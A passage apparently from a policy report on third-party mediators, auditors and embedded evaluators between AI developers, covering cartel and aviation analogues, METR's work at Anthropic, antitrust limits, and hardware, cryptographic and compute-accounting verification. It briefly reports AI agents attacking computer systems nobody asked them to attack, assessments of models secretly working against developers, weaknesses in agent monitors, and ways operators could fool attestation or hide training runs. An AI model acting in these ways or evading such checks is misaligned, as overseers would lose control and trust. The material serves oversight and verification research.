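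It is also unclear how much the cartel needed the consultancy. The Commission argued that the cartel could not have functioned without AC-Treuhand's work. AC-Treuhand answered that the producers could have replaced it at any time, and that by 1997 at the latest they were calculating the quota deviations themselves, supervised by Akzo, the largest of them. The court found a decisive link between AC-Treuhand's work and the harm to competition, but did not settle the exact extent of its involvement. Much of the contested evidence came from Akzo, which had a reason to exaggerate the consultancy's role, because under the Commission's rules a company that had played the decisive part in a cartel could lose its immunity from fines.

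That rule may also help explain why cartels hire outsiders. The European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) points out that a member who supervises the others risks being treated as the ringleader. AC-Treuhand did similar work for producers of heat stabilisers, a type of plastic additive. According to the European Commission (2009), the firm organised the meetings where members took their main decisions, monthly for one product and quarterly for another. The In-House Lawyer's *Commission turns up the heat on cartels* quotes the Commission's finding that the meetings took place in Zurich with "the express purpose of escaping the Commission's jurisdiction". In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union described how the firm supplied sales data, offered to moderate when tensions arose and encouraged the producers to compromise.

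The peroxide cartel ended in 1999 when its members could not agree on new quotas. Early in 2000, Akzo confessed and escaped a fine, while the others had to pay nearly €70 million in total. A member of the heat stabiliser cartel also informed on the rest. An auditor could detect a member that oversold but could not stop one from going to the authorities, and the first to confess stood to gain a lot. AC-Treuhand paid €1,000 in the peroxide case, because the Commission had rarely pursued a consultancy before, and two fines of €174,000 each in the heat stabiliser case.

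If competition law permitted an agreement on AI, the agreement would not be at risk from members confessing to it. But developers would find cheating harder to detect than the chemical producers did. A chemical company notices when a rival cheats because it loses customers, while a developer may not notice a rival's secret training run. Developers would therefore depend much more on the auditor to find what a rival had left out of its reports.

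### Airlines and the ASIAS data pool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds a programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), to bring together airlines' records of their flights. Each airline sees only its own flights, so a hazard that causes one odd event at each of ten airlines may go unnoticed by all of them. The records also contain much that an airline would not want a competitor, a regulator or a newspaper to see.

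MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, operates ASIAS. According to ASIAS, MITRE safeguards the airlines' data in de-identified form, under agreements that govern their use. The data include digital recordings from flights and safety reports by crews and maintenance staff. In return, according to ASIAS's *About* page, each airline can compare its record with an aggregate norm that identifies nobody. If the data point to a hazard across the system, a working group evaluates it and passes its findings to a joint safety team, which decides whether to take it further.

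The airlines turned to MITRE because disclosing their mistakes could hurt them, not because negotiations between them had broken down. The FAA could penalise an airline for mistakes it reported, and sharing them with competitors could embarrass it. The NBAA, which represents business aviation, calls MITRE a trusted third party and lists confidentiality and non-punitive reporting among the programme's foundations. MITRE attributes the partners' willingness to share data to its own "trustworthiness and objectivity". It has an interest in saying so, but operators have continued to join. The Flight Safety Foundation counted 45 airlines and 15 business operators in 2015, and the NBAA (2019) reported 47 airlines and 88 business operators by April 2019.

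Trust took time to build. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the business operators were willing to join because of work on pooling flight data that had begun about 15 years earlier. The pool's first uses were also narrow. The timeline on ASIAS's *About* pages shows that the programme received its charter in 2007, finished a first study of cockpit terrain warnings in 2008 and offered its first benchmarks in 2010. The terrain study led an industry and government team to adopt three measures to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground.

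The effect of ASIAS on accidents is hard to isolate. The same timeline lists an 83% fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents, but the safety team reported that figure in the year ASIAS began, so the programme cannot have caused it. By then, fatal accidents were so rare that a further fall would be hard to attribute to any one measure.

ASIAS is the most encouraging of the five cases for AI developers, but it also requires the least of its members. An airline gives up no sales by contributing, and it learns about hazards that could destroy its own aircraft. The incentive constraint is easy to satisfy because a false report would only make the airline's own benchmarks less useful, and much of the data comes from instruments. Developers could pool reports of dangerous model behaviour or attempted misuse on similar terms. The same pool would be a poor way to police a limit on training, because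 its operator could not name or punish a developer that broke the limit.

### Comparing the five

| Third party | What it learned privately | What it held | What it checked | How a side could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican | Each side's positions and flexibility | Nothing | Nothing under the treaty | Reject a proposal, at a cost in public opinion |
| Algeria | The commitments each side would make | Nearly $8 billion in Iranian assets | Whether the hostages had left | Difficult once the exchange had begun |
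| UN and Türkiye | Little that the rivals could not also see | Nothing | Cargo and crews, jointly with the rivals | Refuse to renew when the term ended |
| AC-Treuhand | Each producer's sales | Secret agreements and records | Sales against quotas | Stop cooperating, or confess and gain immunity |
| MITRE | Flight data and safety reports | The pooled data | Hazards, not compliance | Stop contributing |

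Confidentiality mattered most where the parties handed over facts that could be used against them, as the airlines and the cartel members did, and least in the grain deal, where the rivals could check for themselves. It let Argentina and Chile speak frankly, but the facts that emerged ruled out a deal until one government changed.

Custody was the most effective method while it lasted, because a third party that holds the asset does not have to persuade anyone to keep a promise. It worked for money, but the secret papers in AC-Treuhand's safe gave the firm no similar control over the producers, because the papers could not be forfeited to anyone. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the Iranian assets is probably access to computing power, which a third party could hold and release in stages.

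Parties leaving did more damage than undetected cheating to the two agreements that collapsed. Russia refused to renew a deal whose inspections were still running, and the peroxide producers failed to agree on new quotas after 29 years of monitoring one another. In both cases the third party could check conduct under the existing terms but could not make new terms attractive to everyone. AI developers' relative positions change much faster than chemical companies' market shares, so an agreement between developers would often face this problem. A longer agreement would give each side fewer chances to leave, but a developer unsure of its future position would be less willing to sign one.

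### What cases chosen after the fact can prove

One well-documented case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. AC-Treuhand's clients show that competitors can maintain an agreement for years without a court to enforce it, and the Vatican's success shows that a mediator can halt an invasion without soldiers or money. All five third parties in the table secured some kind of working arrangement, and they are familiar partly for that reason, since historians have little to write about when both sides ignore a mediator.

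With cartels, the distortion can make outside auditors look either less or more effective than they are. The known cartels are those that authorities uncovered, often because a member confessed. If a good auditor makes members less likely to quarrel and confess, the most successful examples are still secret, and the known ones understate what an auditor can do. But a 29-year cartel attracts attention because it is unusual, and many others may have hired a consultancy and collapsed within months.

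The sequence of events within a case is better evidence of a mediator's effect than the final result. The Pope's message arrived when an invasion was apparently hours away, and the invasion did not happen, so it is reasonable to credit him with stopping it. The treaty came six years later, after a lost war and a change of government, so the mediator's contribution to it is far less certain. The peroxide cartel apparently continued for about three years after AC-Treuhand stopped calculating deviations from the quotas, which suggests that by then the members could do this themselves.

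The five cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. Algeria held money in escrow, but the bargain could also be completed in a day, and both governments wanted it finished. Nobody can tell from this case alone whether escrow would have worked between less willing parties.

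## Third parties between AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Since mid-2025, rival AI developers have gone from testing each other's released models to letting outsiders study unreleased ones. These outsiders receive confidential information from a company and check some of it. In theory, a mediator would do this for all the leading developers and then recommend terms to them, but none of these outsiders does so yet.

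### From shared tests to public pledges

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models without a third party, and both published the results that August. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether a model makes things up. Because the tests covered only released models, neither company had to reveal how far its unreleased work had advanced, which is what a rival would most want to know before agreeing to slow down.

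The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, handles more sensitive information. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The Forum is mainly a facilitator, since what one member reports is meant to reach the others. Like the airlines in ASIAS, the members gain from hearing about shared hazards and have little reason to lie about them, but they would have much more reason to misstate how quickly their next model was improving.

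The pledges of 2026 concern that pace directly. A statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* called for slower development in July, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He proposed three steps:

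1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei called it the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

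On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and deadlines for the auditors followed in December. Developers have also held talks on a shared standards body, which could turn "adequate testing" into a list of tests that an auditor can check. It would become a mediator only if it also heard each developer's position in confidence and used what it heard to propose terms.

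*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had already begun to follow parts of it voluntarily, with measures that include a 14-day waiting period. A fixed wait is easier to verify than a promise to be careful, because an evaluator only has to compare two dates. It also delays a developer by the same amount however large its lead, so developers can agree to it without revealing their leads.

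### METR inside Anthropic

The fullest test of an embedded evaluator so far is the work of METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains Anthropic's reasons for the arrangement. Anthropic wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

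Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. To ensure independence, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

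METR now has a stronger right to publish its reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of an internal report. The review was done in October under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any of it, though Anthropic did neither. Under the terms Anthropic announced that month, it has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic's statement of these terms appears in a Ukrainian-language article, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

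METR's main study, which examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, began on 12 August, two months before that announcement. Anthropic kept a broader right to redact anything in it that was not already public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewing about fifteen employees and analysing internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

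METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration,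 and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ..." They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could list the evidence it had seen but could not share, and could state which conclusions depended on it.

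METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic withdrew this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A pacing agreement might set limits on this division. METR was able to disclose the withdrawal, so readers know that the check was not completed.

### Candour in confidence

Anthropic told METR more in private than it told the public. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a confidential version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have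 told readers more than "less than two".

The private version also allowed METR to disagree with the company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public version would have had much less evidence for that judgement.

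This fits the theory of mediation and the Columbia experiment, where players were more honest with a confidential mediator than with each other. But it is one case, and the two versions differed only slightly. Anthropic may also have written the private version mainly for its own managers, in which case it would have been just as frank without METR.

The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model has to rely on what each side says. METR has an advantage over that mediator because it examined data and interviewed the people who produced them, so it acted partly as a verifier. Anthropic could withhold a fact from METR, but it would have found it harder to invent one consistent with the records.

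METR also differs from that mediator in what it keeps secret. The mediator in the model sometimes hides how strong a developer is, whereas METR kept its evidence confidential but published its conclusion about Anthropic's strength. The same day, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Competitors learned that Anthropic was speeding up, though not how, and this may make them less willing to slow down. The public also has a strong interest in knowing about a developer's progress, but an evaluator that reports it publicly cannot also hide it from rivals to broker a deal.

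### OpenAI's four assessors

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

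OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

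The rule about conversations protects OpenAI from having a careless remark published as fact. However, an employee may be the only source for a broken commitment, and a company has little reason to confirm that it broke one. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. If OpenAI sometimes refused to confirm harmless details too, readers could not tell whether a refusal indicated a broken commitment.

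### What nobody does yet

The next table sorts the arrangements by what they do. "Recommends terms" means proposing limits or exchanges to several competing developers.

| Arrangement | Hears in confidence | Recommends terms | Verifies | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | No third party | No | Each tests the other's released models | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Shares reports among members | No limits on pace | No | No |
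| *Pacing the Frontier* statement | No | Calls publicly for slower progress | No | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, from one company | No | Partly | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Yes, from one company | No | Yes, as planned | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes, from one company | No | Selected claims | No |
| White House accord | No | Common pledges, such as using auditors | Leaves this to the auditors | No |
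| Shared standards body (under discussion) | Undecided | Possibly common tests | Undecided | Undecided |

METR comes closest to filling the gap, because it already works with competitors. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In 2026 it also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found weaknesses in both. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess each company regularly and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. But that assessment is meant to tell the public how large the risk is, and METR did not propose to use what it learns to suggest terms to the companies.

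The confidentiality rules that make METR acceptable to competing developers would also make it harder for METR to mediate between them. In February, METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, which they discuss under codenames. This reduces the risk that one developer's secrets reach another, but also prevents most METR staff from comparing the developers' unreleased models. To mediate between two developers, METR would need permission from both for a few people to see both sets of results.

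Suppose two developers would each accept a six-month limit on new training runs if neither is more than three months ahead. An evaluator that had tested both developers' unreleased models could recommend the limit if the gap was three months or less, and otherwise say only that it had no recommendation. The developers would not have to trust each other's claims, and neither would see the other's models.

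Even a refusal to recommend an agreement would reveal to both developers that the gap exceeded three months. The evaluator could make this less certain by also withholding its recommendation at random in one-sixth of the cases where the gap was small. If the chance of a small gap was 60%, the evaluator would refuse 50% of the time, 40% because the gap was large and 10% at random. A refusal would then mean an 80% chance of a large gap. The developers would lose one in six of the agreements they could have had, but they might accept that because a developer that was sure it was far behind might race harder.

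Any such scheme would also make the evaluator a more attractive target for spies. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that held the private results of several leading developers would need protection comparable to the developers' own.

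### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all, because it lacks independence and staff and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that many METR employees would probably have to withdraw under the standards of financial auditing. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

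The November assessment illustrates the concern. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic during the period in question, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also admitted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Even a small amount of leniency would reduce what a clean report is worth to a competitor. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has broken a limit, and that a fully independent evaluator would report 80% of breaches and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a breach falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.80), or about 5%. If the evaluator fears losing access and keeps quiet about half the breaches it would otherwise have reported, the chance is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.80), or about 13%. A competitor that cannot tell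 which kind of evaluator it is dealing with may keep a secret training programme going just in case.

METR's record is the best evidence that an outside evaluator can criticise an AI developer. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. It objected, for example, that the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. In November it questioned whether Anthropic had already passed its own warning threshold. An evaluator eager to please would probably have avoided raising either issue. METR relies on donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

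Staffing depends partly on money, and METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But Gyges's objection about authority remains. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic dropped the check on its use of computing power midway through the study. A mediator can work without authority, but a verifier needs at least a right of access that the company cannot quietly withdraw. Amodei's proposed law would require embedded evaluators, which could provide that right. Until then, the best protection is that METR can announce when a company shuts it out, so that competitors can respond.

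Anthropic is directly paying its other main evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, which raises a different question about independence. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

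Accenture brings far more people than METR can, but it will depend more on its client. Paying evaluators from a pool funded by all developers would reduce that dependence, especially if someone else assigned evaluators to companies. AC-Treuhand's clients paid it jointly, and it audited them against one another for years. However, an evaluator that all developers pay together may become lenient towards the whole industry, even if it favours none of them. That leniency would matter far more to the public than to rivals checking up on each other.

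### Should the evidence be public?

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about verification is premature, because companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks outside investigators should instead produce new evidence about whether people could lose control of AI, and publish as much of it as possible.

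Publication would help competitors learn from each other. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how those rivals monitor their models, because sharing such details privately is very hard, socially and legally. She notes that companies have tried exchanging evidence privately and found it very difficult. Scientists outside the industry could also judge the evidence for themselves. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but would gain much less than employees do from faster development. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, which is the strongest answer available to Gyges.

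A developer that publishes a better way of catching misbehaving agents loses little and makes other companies safer. But a detailed account of how it doubled its rate of progress could help everyone else do the same, so a developer that wants to slow the race has a reason to keep it secret. In METR's assessment, these two kinds of evidence were hard to separate, because the evidence that best showed how fast Anthropic was moving was also the most useful to its competitors.

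Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that they had to do so more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. One remedy is to show the full version to a second body that is not a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Two evaluators under the same duty of confidence could also review each other's conclusions. Neither remedy would bring in scientists from outside the companies and their chosen evaluators, which is what Cotra most wants.

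Informing the public and advising rival developers may eventually require separate institutions, because a public investigator should reveal as much as it safely can, while a mediator has to promise each developer that it will keep certain information from the other. A body known for publishing its findings would find that promise hard to make.

### How little the companies have promised

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about risks from AI, has criticised the companies for promising so little. A pledge to bring in auditors does not by itself limit how fast anyone trains a model. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Two months after he called for a slower pace, METR reported that his company was moving about twice as fast as before.

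OpenAI's pledge also weakened as it became an agreement. Altman had promised evaluators with employee-level access. In November, OpenAI gave its assessors access to selected models, records and staff, depending on what each project needed. It presented this as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz thought the new arrangement might well satisfy the accord but not the promise. A common pledge has to be acceptable to its most reluctant signatory, and companies that had promised more can use it as an excuse to do less.

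In the companies' defence, small promises are easier to keep and to check. ASIAS also began with narrow studies of hazards that no airline wanted to hide. Some restraint has already happened without any agreement. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. They were responding to problems in their own models, so this is weak evidence of whether either company would hold back a safe model because others were not ready. Häggström's criticism is fair as a description of what the pledges would achieve on their own, but the pledges are more valuable if evaluators use their current access to work out how to check a stricter limit later.

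### What antitrust law may forbid

Stricter limits could be illegal in the United States. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

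A pact to cap training runs looks like a limit on output. Developers could argue that it limits research instead, and that common safety tests make AI products more trustworthy and so easier to sell. A court might then weigh the effects, but the companies could not be sure in advance that it would. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a small chance of being found liable may deter a company from signing.

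Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The Justice Department has also treated slower innovation as an antitrust problem. In 1969 it sued the large American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. Unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement, which would have made cars dirtier, a pacing agreement is meant to make AI safer, but it also restricts how hard companies try to outdo each other.

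A neutral body does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. Courts can treat competitors as conspirators even if each deals only with the same intermediary, as long as they have an understanding with one another. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software took confidential data from competing landlords and recommended rents to each of them. The landlords did not have to follow the recommendations. In 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that restricts its use of such data.

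A mediator between AI developers would work in much the same way, collecting secrets from competitors and privately recommending what each should do. Its purpose would be very different from raising rents, but a lawyer would worry most about its method. Embedded evaluators who report on one company at a time run much less antitrust risk, since no competitor has to agree to anything. Antitrust law may be one reason developers have found verifiers but not yet a mediator.

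Encouragement from the White House does not remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity even if officials knew of or approved their scheme, because Congress had not authorised it. A sympathetic administration could decline to prosecute, but states, customers and the next administration could still sue.

There are several safer routes:

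- **A standards organisation.** A 2004 law protects standards bodies that register with the government from triple damages, and has courts judge their work under the rule of reason. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it.
- **Advance advice.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to challenge it. The answer does not bind private plaintiffs.
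- **A government-sponsored agreement.** Under the Defense Production Act, companies that join a voluntary agreement the government has approved for national defence gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.
- **A new law.** Congress could exempt safety agreements or simply impose the same limits on every developer, which would leave the companies nothing to agree on.

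Altman has said that the companies need no exemption to begin, and the law does allow the early steps. A company may slow its own training, admit evaluators, publish its safety methods and promise the public that it will wait before releasing a model. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, since the courts protect joint petitions to the government. All the 2026 company commitments that have taken effect so far are of this kind or close to it.

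The antitrust difficulty starts when one company's restraint depends on another's. Courts do not treat similar conduct alone as proof of an agreement, because competitors often respond to the same events in the same way. But if an executive said "we will slow down if they do" and both companies then slowed down, a plaintiff could use the statement as evidence of an agreement. Companies in a stag hunt need this kind of assurance from each other. Developers can take the first steps alone without an antitrust exemption, but they would probably want one before letting a mediator tell each of them how far to go.

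## Verification systems and agreements between states

METR needed Anthropic's permission to study the company, and Anthropic withdrew part of that permission partway through the study. A government would be even less willing to let a rival country's assessors into its AI laboratories. Some engineers are therefore building systems that could do part of a trusted person's work without anyone seeing the laboratories' secrets.

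A trusted third party establishes facts, keeps them confidential and uses them as promised. A machine can do the last two fairly well because it can run a fixed program, return one agreed answer and lose everything else when someone cuts the power. Establishing facts is harder because a machine has only the data that people or sensors supply.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, which the computer's other software cannot read or change. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe how this works:

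1. The verifier sends the processor a new random number.
2. The processor computes a *hash* of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key held in the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

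The random number prevents the computer's owner from reusing an old attestation.

This adds little computing time. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which the sealed area slowed AI models by less than 7%. In their own tests on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), hashing each model took about a minute and was done only once. Hardware attestation then added about 0.1% to the running time.

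The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, which could keep a copy of the key or build in a hidden weakness. An American or Chinese inspector would have reason to doubt an attestation from a chip made in the other country. The computer's owner can also attack it physically. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they read the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered signing keys from Intel hardware. An owner with such a key can forge attestations. Tamper-proof enclosures would make this harder, but a government under inspection controls the building and has a far larger budget than the researchers had.

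Attestation also covers only the chips being attested, so a developer could run the agreed program on one set of chips and a forbidden training run on another. A verifier who has never seen the program also learns little from its hash. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that full attestation is practical only for open models and open software. For secret code, they suggest that a public AI model could read the code inside the sealed area and report whether it breaks agreed rules, which would give a weaker guarantee.

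### Proofs of which model gave an answer

Cryptography can make verification depend on mathematics rather than on trust in the chip maker. A developer publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the parameters without revealing them. It then supplies, with each answer, a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

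Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system of this kind, FlashProve. Its main purpose is to let users check that nobody has substituted another model. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out that a company hosting a model for others could save money by secretly using a weaker one. Anthropic also says that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. For example, an evaluator could test a model inside a company and record the model's commitment. Outsiders could later check that the company was selling access to that model and not a more dangerous one.

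FlashProve, a prototype, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary use, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is still fast enough for spot checks. For comparison, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint in which a much smaller model needed 150 seconds on one processor core for each token (a word or part of a word).

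Suppose the developer has to record all its answers before a verifier picks some at random and demands proofs. Proving one answer in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the developer's costs. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would expose at least one substitution 95% of the time.

Proofs about training would be more useful for pacing, because they could show how much computing power went into a model. But they are much harder to produce, and most earlier systems covered only a model's answers or light adjustments to it. If training proofs had FlashProve's overhead, proving a $100 million run would cost at least $7 billion. Developers would probably accept an overhead of a few per cent.

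Even a perfect proof covers only the model a developer has committed to. It does not show that this model is safe, or that the developer has no better model in reserve.

### Accounting for computing power

To rule out a secret model, inspectors have to look at the chips that could train one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into confirming that operators have accurately declared their uses of large-scale computing and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

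For a known data centre, inspectors could compare the work its chips did with the work its operator declares. Suppose sensors on the power supply indicate that the chips did between 95 and 105 units of work in a month. The operator declares 60 units for a permitted training run and 38 for serving customers. The total of 98 falls within the measured range, but the operator could still hide a secret run by overstating how much work the permitted one took. To catch this, inspectors rerun random segments of the permitted run on a small cluster that both sides guard, and check that the results match the operator's records.

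The operator could still be hiding up to 7 units, because the sensors are not exact. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 7% margin equals the work of 7,000 chips, enough for a large secret training run. Better sensors would reduce this margin.

Baker and colleagues, whose study draws on 18 expert interviews, describe six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
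| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and inspectors repeat samples of the work | Operators might fake data or code that passes the checks |
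| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | A state may be unable to show its evidence to others |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, and that together the layers would compensate for one another's weaknesses. But they expect that states could circumvent the three technical layers until substantial research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology.

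The human layers may weaken as AI improves. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that somebody reports it that year. If AI systems do most of the work and only 50 people know, the chance falls to 22%.

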